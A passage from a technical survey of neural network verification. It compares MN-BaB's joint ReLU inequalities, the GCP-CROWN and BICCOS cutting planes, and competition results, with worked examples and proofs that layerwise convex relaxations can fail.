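In branch-and-bound, a relaxation's speed can matter more than its tightness. De Palma and colleagues tested Active Set on the Base network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,172 ReLUs. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) collects published results for 100 properties of this network, counting each timeout as 3,600 seconds.

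| Method | Relaxation | Cases per property | Average time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-based branch-and-bound | Triangle | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| Active Set | Affine-plus-ReLU | 12,005 | 382 s | 7% |
| β-CROWN | Triangle | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |

β-CROWN, the verifier from *Beta-CROWN*, got through about 4,000 times as many cases per second as the LP-based method. Active Set examined 17 times fewer cases than β-CROWN but took 56 times as long over each, so its tighter bounds didn't pay for themselves here. The runs come from different papers and probably different machines, but hardware is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

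A verifier can also combine fast bounds with tighter ones. De Palma and colleagues used fast bounds for the easier properties and Active Set for the harder ones. MN-BaB first bounds each case with DeepPoly, then computes a tighter bound with joint inequalities.

### The dual bound

MN-BaB handles joint inequalities in the same way as *Beta-CROWN* handles splits. To bound an output from above, it starts with a linear expression in the outputs of the last ReLU layer and works backwards. At each ReLU layer it takes four steps:

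1. It adds the layer's joint inequalities to the expression, each with a multiplier γ ≥ 0.
2. As in ordinary bound propagation, it replaces each unstable neuron's output with its upper line or its lower line y ≥ αz, depending on the sign of the coefficient. A neuron that an earlier split has fixed gets its exact value.
3. It adds the split conditions, each with a multiplier β ≥ 0.
4. It substitutes the equations for the weighted sums, which gives an expression in the previous layer's outputs.

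(The paper bounds outputs from below, so its signs are reversed.)

For the example network, step 1 uses the joint inequality 2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2:

f ≤ p + 2q + γ(2 + a + b − 2p − 2q).

The term in brackets is never negative for the real network, so adding it keeps the bound valid. As long as γ is at most 1/2, neither p nor q has a negative coefficient, and the upper lines p ≤ 1 + a/2 and q ≤ 1 + b/2 give

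f ≤ 3 − 2γ + a/2 + b = 3 − 2γ + (3/2)x₁ − (1/2)x₂ ≤ 5 − 2γ.

At γ = 0 this equals the triangle relaxation's bound of 5, and at γ = 1/2 it gives the true maximum of 4 without solving an LP or splitting.

As in the earlier dual methods, any allowed values of α, β and γ give a valid bound. MN-BaB improves these values with projected gradient steps. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU does quickly. On the smallest network, MN-BaB processes up to 400 cases in a batch.

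It computes the pre-activation bounds in the same way. All neurons in a layer share one set of parameters for their upper bounds and another for their lower bounds, because separate parameters for every neuron would take too much memory. Sharing may make these bounds looser, but they remain valid.

Ferrari and colleagues prove completeness by considering the point where every ReLU is fixed. The lines are then exact, and the best β makes the bound exact too. The proof doesn't need the joint inequalities, which are meant to settle cases long before that point. The proof also assumes the best β, which a limited number of gradient steps may not reach.

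### Reusing the inequalities after a split

A joint inequality that holds for every input in the original set also holds on every subset, so a verifier can derive the inequalities once, before the first split, and use them in every subproblem. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* relies on the same fact for its cuts.

In the example, the inequality stays useful after a split. When the first neuron is on, p = a and the inequality becomes q ≤ 1 + (b − a)/2. When it is off, p = 0 and the inequality becomes q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2. Both are at least as tight as the triangle's upper line q ≤ 1 + b/2, because a ≥ 0 in the first case and a ≤ 0 in the second. Each is the exact upper side of the convex hull over its half of the diamond, so deriving new inequalities after the split would not help. In a larger network it could help, since a split narrows the pre-activation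 bounds, but the verifier would have to repeat the derivation for thousands of cases.

### Choosing the neuron to split

A common branching rule, BaBSR, comes from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). It roughly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the estimate comes from the dual bound, where a split removes the term for that neuron's relaxation. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best candidates from BaBSR and simulates one split on each before choosing one, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

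Neither rule considers joint inequalities, so both may favour a neuron whose error these inequalities already limit. MN-BaB's rule, active constraint score branching (ACS), uses the multipliers γ instead. A positive γ after optimization means that the inequality affects the bound, and a larger γ means a stronger effect. For each neuron, MN-BaB multiplies the coefficient of the neuron's output in every joint inequality by that inequality's γ and adds up the results. It does the same for the neuron's weighted sum, then adds the absolute values of the two totals to get the score. In the example, with γ = 1/2, both neurons score 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1.5. Computing the scores takes almost no extra time because the multipliers are already known.

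MN-BaB then divides each score by the estimated cost of the split, which Ferrari and colleagues call cost-adjusted branching (CAB). After a split in layer k of a network with L layers, it recomputes the bounds only for later layers, so the estimated number of arithmetic operations is

2d_{k+1}C_{k+1} + … + 2d_L C_L.

Here dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i and Cᵢ is the amount of computation needed to substitute back from that layer to the input. The factor of 2 is there because each neuron needs an upper and a lower bound. Splits in early layers take more computation, so they need higher scores to be chosen. The estimate covers only the next step and ignores how the split affects the computation needed for later ones.

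### Results

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with β-CROWN and with ERAN, which combines PRIMA with an exact mixed-integer encoding of some neurons. The table gives the percentage of the first 1,000 test images that each verifier proved robust, or of the first 100 for the three residual networks (ResNets). The average time per image is in brackets. MN-BaB's time limit was between 360 and 2,000 seconds per image, depending on the network.

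| Network | Training | ε | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB, BaBSR + CAB | MN-BaB, ACS + CAB | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 73.2 (38 s) | 71.6 (46 s) | 71.0 (21 s) | 70.3 (26 s) | 73.2 |
| Digits, ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 78.6 (6 s) | 77.7 (78 s) | 78.3 (21 s) | 77.2 (46 s) | 78.6 |
| Digits, ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.18 | 0.5 (142 s) | – | 19.2 (86 s) | 17.6 (91 s) | 37.3 |
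| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | PGD | 2/255 | 47.2 (54 s) | 46.3 (18 s) | 46.1 (16 s) | 45.8 (18 s) | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 48.2 (128 s) | 50.3 (55 s) | 49.4 (50 s) | 51.5 (37 s) | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet6-A | PGD | 1/255 | 45 (115 s) | 52 (263 s) | 48 (203 s) | 55 (171 s) | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet6-B | stronger PGD | 1/255 | 66 (49 s) | 67 (106 s) | 65 (51 s) | 67 (38 s) | 71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet8-A | PGD | 1/255 | 11 (363 s) | 18 (497 s) | 19 (391 s) | 23 (371 s) | 70 |

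ERAN settled every case on both the ConvSmall and ConvBig digit networks, which no branch-and-bound verifier did. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that such networks had become poor benchmarks, and trained the three ResNets to be more accurate and harder to verify. ResNet6-A classifies 84% of images correctly, compared with 63% for the CIFAR-10 ConvBig.

MN-BaB did best on the harder networks. The abstract's gain of "up to 28%" apparently refers to ResNet8-A, where MN-BaB verified 23 images and β-CROWN verified 18. Up to 47 more images could have been verifiable but remained unsettled.

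ACS beat BaBSR on ConvBig for CIFAR-10 and on all three ResNets, but did worse on the other four networks. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this to more of the joint inequalities being active on larger networks, which makes the scores more informative. ConvSuper doesn't fit this pattern, because ACS did worse there even though the network has the most neurons (88,500).

### Separating the inequalities from the branching

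The next table gives the number of images verified out of 100 for ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, which have the same architecture. Average times are in brackets.

| Relaxation | Branching rule | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron | none | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| Joint | none | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4.1 s) |
| Single-neuron | BaBSR | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| Joint | BaBSR | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
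| Single-neuron | BaBSR + CAB | 46 (219 s) | 63 (65 s) |
| Joint | BaBSR + CAB | 48 (203 s) | 65 (51 s) |
| Joint | FSB | 45 (240 s) | 64 (67 s) |
| Joint | ACS | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
| Joint | ACS + CAB | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

On ResNet6-B, joint inequalities without branching verified as many images as branch-and-bound with single-neuron relaxations and BaBSR, in about a twentieth of the time. Branching provides some of the same benefit, however, so joint inequalities add less when combined with it. On ResNet6-A, they verify nine more images without branching, five more with BaBSR, and two more with BaBSR + CAB.

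Ferrari and colleagues write that joint inequalities verify 20% more images on ResNet6-A. That figure compares 46 images with 55, and seven of the nine extra images come from the switch from BaBSR to ACS. ACS can't work without the joint inequalities' multipliers, so the inequalities contributed to those seven as well. In this test they seem to have helped more by guiding where to split than by tightening the bounds, although differences of a few images per hundred are too small to establish this firmly.

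The number of cases fell much more than the average time. To reach the same bound, MN-BaB needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer cases with joint inequalities than without them, and ACS reduced the number by a further factor of 10 to 100 on most properties. The average times understate the improvement because images that time out under both settings count as 600 seconds in each. The full method made little difference on easy properties, but on some hard ones the version with single-neuron bounds and BaBSR took up to 33 times as long.

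### When the extra cost pays

The results look less favourable on networks that Ferrari and colleagues didn't choose. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, which presents a rival verifier built on β-CROWN, reports results for four CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, with 200 images each:

| Network | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 44.0% (5.8 s) | 42.5% (68 s) | 50.0% |
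| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0% (5.6 s) | 46.0% (38 s) | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 41.5% (50 s) | 35.0% (140 s) | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5% (5.9 s) | 49.0% (71 s) | 57.5% |

MN-BaB never verified more images than β-CROWN and took 3 to 12 times as long. The β-CROWN figures come from the β-CROWN paper, so the times are only roughly comparable.

The oval21 benchmark seems well suited to tighter relaxations. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the benchmark's designers wanted every property to be hard, so they chose each perturbation size using the radii at which single-neuron bounds start to fail and attacks start to succeed. On the 2021 sample of 30 properties, MN-BaB verified 10 and α,β-CROWN 11. On the 2022 sample, MN-BaB came second with 19 to α,β-CROWN's 25, but α,β-CROWN was by then using general cutting planes. In *Clip-and-Verify*,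 Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) reran β-CROWN without cuts on the 2022 sample, and it verified 20.

Joint inequalities are most likely to help when a search without them would run out of time, since they add work to every case and easy properties don't need them. But they don't help on every hard network. MN-BaB did worse than β-CROWN on CNN-A-Mix, even though β-CROWN left plenty of room for improvement there. The ablation is the best evidence for joint inequalities because it changes one component at a time within the same program, but it covers only two networks.

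### Later work

Marabou, a verifier that runs mainly on CPUs, now has an option that avoids recomputing joint bounds after each split. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz compute these bounds only before the first split and use DeepPoly for all the subproblems that follow. They jointly relax only two or three neurons of one layer, chosen with a score adapted from a branching rule. To tighten a joint bound, they go through every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keep the loosest of the resulting bounds, so each joint bound is itself a small branch-and-bound problem.

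With a limit of 235 minutes per query, this version of Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries about digit classifiers. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly alone and 94 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons. One 800-neuron network accounts for 65 of the 99 queries gained over DeepPoly, and DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy queries. However, on a network with products and a softmax, using joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the partial version, but took almost two hours per query on average.

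Zhou and colleagues instead improve the pre-activation bounds in each case. β-CROWN normally keeps the bounds it computed at the start, because recomputing them takes too long. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, turns each split condition into a linear inequality on the network's inputs, then tightens the pre-activation bounds using only the part of the input box that satisfies it. For a single inequality, sorting the inputs by a ratio of coefficients gives the exact answer. A faster version shrinks the input box to fit the inequality and re-evaluates stored linear bounds over the smaller box. On one network this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for full recomputation.

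They combined this clipping with BICCOS, the method from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025). BICCOS uses cases already settled to derive inequalities that link several neurons. The table shows the number of properties verified on the 2022 oval sample and on larger networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, image datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

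| Method | Oval, 2022 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 119 | 135 |
| With BICCOS | 25 | 121 | 138 |
| With clipping | 22 | 126 | 140 |
| With both | 27 | 131 | 144 |
| At most | 29 | 168 | 157 |

The inequalities from BICCOS helped more than clipping on the small oval networks, and clipping helped more on the two larger benchmarks. On all three benchmarks, using both methods gave at least the sum of their separate gains, so tighter pre-activation bounds don't make inequalities between neurons redundant.

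## General cutting planes in bound propagation

The inequalities that PRIMA and MN-BaB use each link the inputs and outputs of a few ReLUs in one layer. Mixed-integer solvers use a much wider class of inequalities, called cutting planes or cuts. A cut can be any linear inequality that holds for the true network and excludes part of the relaxed set, and it may contain variables from many layers. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* introduced GCP-CROWN, which made such cuts usable in bound propagation on a GPU. GCP-CROWN relied on a mixed-integer solver to find the cuts, which limited it to small networks. BICCOS instead derives cuts from the cases that branch-and-bound has already settled.

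### What a cut can contain

Write zᵢ for the weighted sums of layer i, yᵢ for its outputs and sᵢ for the on/off switches of the mixed-integer encoding. A general cut has the form

Σᵢ (hᵢ·zᵢ + gᵢ·yᵢ + kᵢ·sᵢ) ≤ d,

where the sum runs over the layers and hᵢ, gᵢ and kᵢ are vectors of coefficients. It may also include the network's inputs. For the example network, 2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2 is a cut without switches, and p ≤ 1 + x₂ is a cut that links an output to an input.

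Because each switch must be 0 or 1, rounding can tighten inequalities on switches. Suppose the other constraints imply 2s + 2s′ ≤ 3 for two switches s and s′. Then s + s′ ≤ 1.5, and since the sum is a whole number, s + s′ ≤ 1. The new inequality excludes s = s′ = 3/4, which the relaxation allowed. Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding cuts, two standard families in commercial solvers, extend this idea to inequalities that also contain continuous variables.

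### Adding a cut to the backward pass

Let c be the left side of a cut. Like MN-BaB with its joint inequalities, GCP-CROWN gives the cut a multiplier β ≥ 0 and starts from

f ≤ f + β(d − c).

Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound because d − c is never negative for the real network. A cut may span several layers, so backward substitution adds the cut's terms to the expression as it reaches each layer.

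Ordinary bound propagation has no switches, so these need a new rule. Suppose the expression contains λy − ωs for an unstable neuron, where λ ≥ 0 and ω comes from the cuts. The mixed-integer encoding has two upper bounds on y, namely y ≤ us and y ≤ z − l(1 − s). Giving the second a weight π between 0 and λ, and the first the remaining weight λ − π, yields

λy − ωs ≤ π(z − l) + [λu − π(u − l) − ω]s.

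Setting π = (λu − ω)/(u − l) makes the square bracket zero, so the switch disappears and only π(z − l) remains. If this π is outside [0, λ], the method uses the nearer endpoint and whichever of s = 0 and s = 1 makes the bound larger. When ω = 0, the result is λ times the triangle's upper line. A cut on the switch therefore changes the slope of the upper line, which still passes through the corner (l, 0). The paper's theorem has a plus sign before ω instead of a minus sign, and *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (the BICCOS paper) corrects this misprint.

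The formula for π handles one neuron at a time and does not account for the effect on earlier layers. So even with the best multipliers, the bound may be looser than the one from an LP with the same cuts.

### Cuts from a mixed-integer solver

GCP-CROWN was motivated by a result on hard properties from the 2021 sample of the oval21 benchmark. A mixed-integer solver with tight pre-activation bounds verified 15 of 30 properties, while the best competition tools verified 11. The solver examined far fewer subproblems than those tools because the cuts it found before branching were often nearly enough to verify the property.

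GCP-CROWN therefore runs the commercial solver CPLEX with branching turned off, only to collect its cuts. Gurobi is usually faster on these problems but cannot export cuts. CPLEX runs on the CPU, with one process per wrong class, while branch-and-bound runs on the GPU and adds any new cuts at every round. If no cuts arrive, the method is the same as β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN starts with the easiest cases, unlike most verifiers, so that the hardest are left until CPLEX has found stronger cuts.

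The next table gives average times and timeouts for the Base, Wide and Deep CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour.

| Network | Mixed-integer solver | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 336 s, 3% | 118 s, 3% | 4.1 s, 0% |
| Wide | 204 s, 0% | 78 s, 2% | 3.0 s, 0% |
| Deep | 77 s, 0% | 5.7 s, 0% | 3.9 s, 0% |

Most of GCP-CROWN's 29-fold speedup on Base comes from three properties on which β-CROWN timed out and GCP-CROWN finished within minutes. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so these three account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average. The average number of cases fell from 208,018 to 2,581 on Base but rose from 41 to 111 on Deep, where β-CROWN had no timeouts.

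On the 2021 oval21 sample, GCP-CROWN verified 23 of the at most 27 properties that could be verified. This was much better than the mixed-integer solver, which uses cuts but computes bounds slowly, and the 2021 version of α,β-CROWN, which computed bounds quickly but did not use cuts.

In that sample, bound propagation alone could not solve 39 of the 270 bounding problems. CPLEX supplied an average of 1,683 cuts for each of the 39, which raised the average lower bound on the margin from −2.54 to about −2.03. A bound of 0 is enough to settle a problem, and the cuts settled 4 without branching. The rest still needed branching, but a modest improvement in the starting bound can eliminate many later subproblems.

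All 65,647 cuts contain at least one switch, and 99.5% span several layers. The paper concludes that single-layer cuts are not optimal in general. The counts are weak evidence for this because they show which cuts CPLEX produces, not which ones tighten the bound. Removing the multi-layer cuts and measuring how much the bound loosens would settle the question.

CPLEX's speed limits network size. On image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with roughly 5 to 30 million parameters, CPLEX could not solve even the first LP within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts.

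### A cut from a settled case

Ordinary branch-and-bound discards a case once it has proved the property there. BICCOS uses the result in the rest of the search. If the case fixed the neurons in a set A on and those in a set B off, then no counterexample has that combination, so every counterexample satisfies

Σ_{i∈A} sᵢ − Σ_{i∈B} sᵢ ≤ |A| − 1.

When each switch is 0 or 1, the left side exceeds |A| − 1 only if every neuron in A is on and every neuron in B is off. The inequality therefore excludes only this combination.

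Unlike the cuts from CPLEX, such a cut may exclude the network's real behavior on some inputs. This is sound because the verifier has already proved the property for those inputs. But a bound computed with the cut covers only the remaining inputs, so it may be lower than the network's true maximum.

Take the example network and the property f ≤ 4, and suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron and then on the first. When both are on, f = 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 4, which settles that case. Writing s_p and s_q for the two switches, the cut is

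s_p + s_q ≤ 1.

It excludes the input (1, 0), for instance, where both neurons are on and f = 3. The encoding requires p ≤ 2s_p and q ≤ 2s_q, so the cut implies p + q ≤ 2, and

f = (p + q) + q ≤ 2 + 2 = 4.

This proves the property for all remaining inputs without a single split, where the triangles alone give 5. The backward pass finds the same bound. For β between 0 and 2, the rule for switches gives

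f ≤ β + ((2 − β)/4)(a + 2) + ((4 − β)/4)(b + 2) = 3 + ((3 − β)/2)x₁ − x₂/2 ≤ 5 − β/2,

which is 4 at β = 2.

However, the cut is useless in the search tree that produced it, because every other open case in that tree differs from the settled one in at least one split and so already satisfies the cut. In this example, the sibling case has the first neuron off and the second on, which reduces the cut to 1 ≤ 1. BICCOS works around this in two ways.

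The first is to strengthen the cut by dropping splits the proof didn't need. In the example, fixing the first neuron as on is enough, because the triangle relaxation of the second then already gives f ≤ 4. The cut becomes s_p ≤ 0, which also excludes the case where the first neuron is on and the second is off. A cut over k neurons excludes one in 2ᵏ on/off combinations, so each dropped split doubles the number of combinations excluded.

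BICCOS keeps every split whose multiplier is positive, since those contribute to the current bound. Among the other splits, it drops those that improved the bound least when the verifier made them, then computes the bound again. If the remaining splits still settle the case, they give a stronger cut. In the experiments, BICCOS could try this once per case, during the first 40 rounds of branching. It also merges cuts when possible. For example, s_p + s_q ≤ 1 and s_p − s_q ≤ 0 add up to 2s_p ≤ 1, so s_p = 0. BICCOS processes cases with few splits first, because they give cuts with few terms even before any splits are dropped.

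The second way is multi-tree search, in which BICCOS grows several shallow trees before the main search, each starting with a different split. A cut from one tree can tighten the bounds in another, as s_p + s_q ≤ 1 did for the unsplit problem above. After a few rounds, BICCOS continues with the tree it has expanded most often and keeps the cuts from all the trees.

All cases share one list of cuts. When a case fixes a neuron on, that neuron's switch equals 1 and its term in each cut becomes a constant. When a case fixes the neuron off, the term is zero. The backward pass makes these adjustments, so the verifier does not have to rewrite the cuts for each case.

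### What BICCOS adds

The BICCOS paper ran all the methods below on the same machine with the same branching rule. The table shows the percentage of properties verified, out of 30 for oval and 200 for each of the others. The "automatic" version turns multi-tree search and CPLEX's cuts on or off depending on the problem's size.

| Benchmark | No cuts (β-CROWN) | CPLEX cuts (GCP-CROWN) | BICCOS cuts | With multi-tree search | Automatic |
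|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
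| Oval, 2022 sample | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

BICCOS's own cuts improved on β-CROWN on all ten benchmarks, with only about 90 to 170 cuts per property. CPLEX's cuts worked much better on the small oval networks. The two kinds seem to complement each other, since the automatic version was best or joint best on every benchmark except the digits.

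The evidence for multi-tree search is much weaker. The paper attributes a significant improvement to it and cites the 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, but that figure is for the automatic version. Adding multi-tree search alone raised the result there from 52.0% to 52.5%. It improved results on two of the ten benchmarks, worsened them on four and made no difference on the other four.

The gains on the two largest benchmarks are small. Of the properties that β-CROWN had not verified and that might be true, BICCOS verified 6 of 49 for CIFAR-100 and 5 of 22 for TinyImageNet. On a hard property, strengthening takes a total of 3 to 20 seconds and multi-tree search takes another 2 to 10 seconds, so a short time limit can cancel the benefit.

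The number of cases usually fell too. On the CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv network, the average dropped from 63,810 without cuts to 18,614 with BICCOS's cuts, but on CNN-A-Mix-4 it rose from 1,566 to 26,609. Each average includes only the properties that method verified by branching, so a method that verifies harder properties can have a higher average.

To check whether the gains came only from the GPU, the researchers also gave their cuts to a mixed-integer solver. On all four benchmarks tested, the solver with these cuts was faster than Venus2, a verifier that also uses a mixed-integer solver and adds similar constraints. This suggests that the cuts are good, but comparing the same solver with and without them would be a more direct test.

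### Learned clauses

Verifiers built on logic solvers similarly record settled cases as clauses. The clause for the example is "the first neuron is off or the second neuron is off". A clause stops the search from entering the same combination again, while a cut can also tighten the bound in a case where none of the cut's neurons has been split, as in the worked example.

Two recent papers improve on the clauses, and their ideas should carry over to cuts. *PICID* (2025) derives each clause from a formal proof that the case contains no counterexample. The clause omits splits that the proof never uses, so the verifier doesn't have to find them by removing splits and recomputing the bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query in later queries on the same network. This is sound when the new query's input set and set of forbidden outputs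 both lie within the old ones, because any combination of splits that had no counterexample in the old query also has none in the new one. For example, a search for the largest robust radius can keep its clauses whenever it moves to a smaller ball.

### Cuts, branching and hardware in the competition

α,β-CROWN, which includes GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, has dominated the annual competition. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported its team's fourth win in a row, and it won again in 2026. The regular track that year had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. On each benchmark the best tool receives 100 points, so the maximum is 2,400. The table shows the first five of the thirteen tools, and the best one that ran without a GPU.

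| Place | Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | GPU |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | GPU |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | GPU |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | GPU |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | GPU |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | CPU |

Hardware cannot explain the order of the top eight tools, because they all ran on the same type of machine, with one A10G GPU, as did the tools in tenth place and last place. A GPU clearly helps the methods that can use it, but NNV came fifth even though only one of its methods, which gives probabilistic guarantees, runs on the GPU.

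SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then bound propagation with no branching or cuts, gives a rough idea of what simple methods can do. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Branching doesn't account for all of that difference, because SuperSimple also ran on a CPU and returned results on fewer benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues describe the best tools as GPU-based bound propagation within branch-and-bound, and do not mention cuts in that summary. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses, proved more properties than PyRAT but ranked below it, probably because NeuralSAT also gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers.

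The runner-up, Vibecheck, is the best argument against giving cuts much of the credit. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Its score was 97% of α,β-CROWN's, yet its description lists no cuts in bound propagation, only bound propagation itself, optimized lower lines, mixed-integer solving and a fast branch-and-bound solver on the GPU. Its mixed-integer solver may still generate cuts internally, as such solvers normally do.

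Cuts are also unlikely to help on many competition benchmarks. The GCP-CROWN paper considered only two of the eight benchmarks scored in 2021 suitable for testing them. In the other six, the networks were small enough for a mixed-integer solver, the networks had so few inputs that splitting the input set worked better, or most instances had counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN had already won in 2021, before it had general cuts. On the 2022 oval sample, where cuts help most, they seem to account for most of its lead over MN-BaB (25 properties to 19), since β-CROWN verified 20 in the later rerun without cuts. The rerun probably used a faster machine than the competition did, but it suggests that cuts may not have been necessary for first place on this benchmark.

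## Why every fixed convex relaxation fails on some network

k-ReLU and PRIMA relax only a few neurons at a time because larger groups take too long to compute. A verifier with unlimited time could relax all the neurons of a layer jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxation*, claimed that this would give exact bounds for every ReLU network. They reversed that conclusion in the final version of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. There, Mao and colleagues prove that even the best joint relaxation of each layer fails on some network, and so does a relaxation that spans 99% of the layers at once.

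The 2024 version relied on a lemma that a ReLU network always turns a convex polytope into another convex polytope. A single layer is enough to refute it. As in the example network, let a = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and take the two neurons

p = ReLU(a),  r = ReLU(−a).

At least one of p and r is always 0, so the pairs (p, r) form an L, with one arm from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 2). No input produces the point (1, 1), but every convex set that contains the L also contains this point, because it is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2). The proofs of the 2026 theorems all depend on points of this kind.

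### The best layerwise relaxation

The best layerwise relaxation, which Mao and colleagues call P₁, works forward through the network one layer at a time. Given a convex region that contains all possible values of one layer, P₁ computes the next layer's values exactly for every point in the region and takes the convex hull of the resulting pairs of layer values. The hull gives the region for the next layer, and P₁ repeats this step until it reaches the output. Mao and colleagues describe k-ReLU and PRIMA as looser versions of P₁.

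P₁ may use only the region it has computed so far, not everything that is true of the real network. Without this restriction, its lower bound would always be exact. If m is the true minimum of the output, "the output is at least m" is a linear inequality about a single layer that holds for the real network, so P₁ could include it.

P₁ is exact on any network with one hidden layer. The output is a linear function of that layer, so it has the same minimum and maximum over the hull as over the values the layer can take. This is why relaxing both neurons jointly gave exactly 4 for the example network. Exactness also makes P₁'s bounds NP-hard to compute, because the Max-Cut networks used to show that exact verification is NP-hard have one hidden layer. When P₁ fails on a deeper network, the cause is information lost between layers, not a lack of computing time.

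### A network that defeats it

P₁ fails on a network that starts with the neurons p and r and then computes

g = |p − 1| + |r − 1|.

This takes a second layer of four ReLUs, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). On one arm of the L, r = 0 and g = |p − 1| + 1, which is at least 1, and the other arm is symmetric. The true minimum is therefore 1, which the network reaches at a = 1 and a = −1. But at the unreachable point p = r = 1, g = 0, which is P₁'s lower bound.

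Two lemmas explain why no layerwise relaxation can do better. By Lemma 3.1, the inequalities for later layers never remove a value that the earlier ones allow. Running the real network forward from any allowed value of a layer gives results that satisfy all the later inequalities, because those inequalities hold for every value in the allowed region.

For Lemma 3.2, we split the network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂. The region that P₁ allows between them is convex and contains everything f₁ can output, so it contains the convex hull of those outputs. For each point in the hull, P₁ also allows the value that f₂ computes there. P₁'s lower bound is therefore at most the minimum of f₂ over the hull, and its upper bound is at least the maximum. In the example, f₁ outputs (p, r) and f₂ computes g.

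The error can be as large as one likes, since multiplying the last layer's weights by T raises it from 1 to T. Theorem 3.3 extends this to any input polytope. (It has to contain more than one point, because every relaxation is exact on a single point.) The proof projects the polytope to one coordinate and rescales that to a number x between −1 and 1. The next layer outputs x + 1 and ReLU(x), which trace a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1). The midpoint of its ends, (1, 1/2), is unreachable, and the later layers compute

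2T|y₁ − 1| + 2T|y₂ − 1/2|

from the two values y₁ and y₂. The true minimum is T, but P₁'s lower bound is at most 0. Changing the sign of the output gives an upper bound that is too high by the same amount.

Scaling up the weights enlarges the error, but it also widens the network's true range. Mao and colleagues therefore also prove that the ratio between the width of P₁'s bounds and the true width can exceed any number. To see this with the L, replace g with the smaller of p and r, which the network can compute as p − ReLU(p − r). The result is 0 for every input, but it is 1 at the unreachable point, so P₁ gives an upper bound of 1 for a network that always outputs 0. The printed proof uses a different first layer, with outputs y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(1 − x), and has a small mistake. It needs a function that is 0 at every reachable point, but the one it gives, y₂(y₁ + y₂ − 1), equals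 2 at the reachable point (0, 2). Replacing the first factor with y₁ fixes this.

### Relaxations that span several layers

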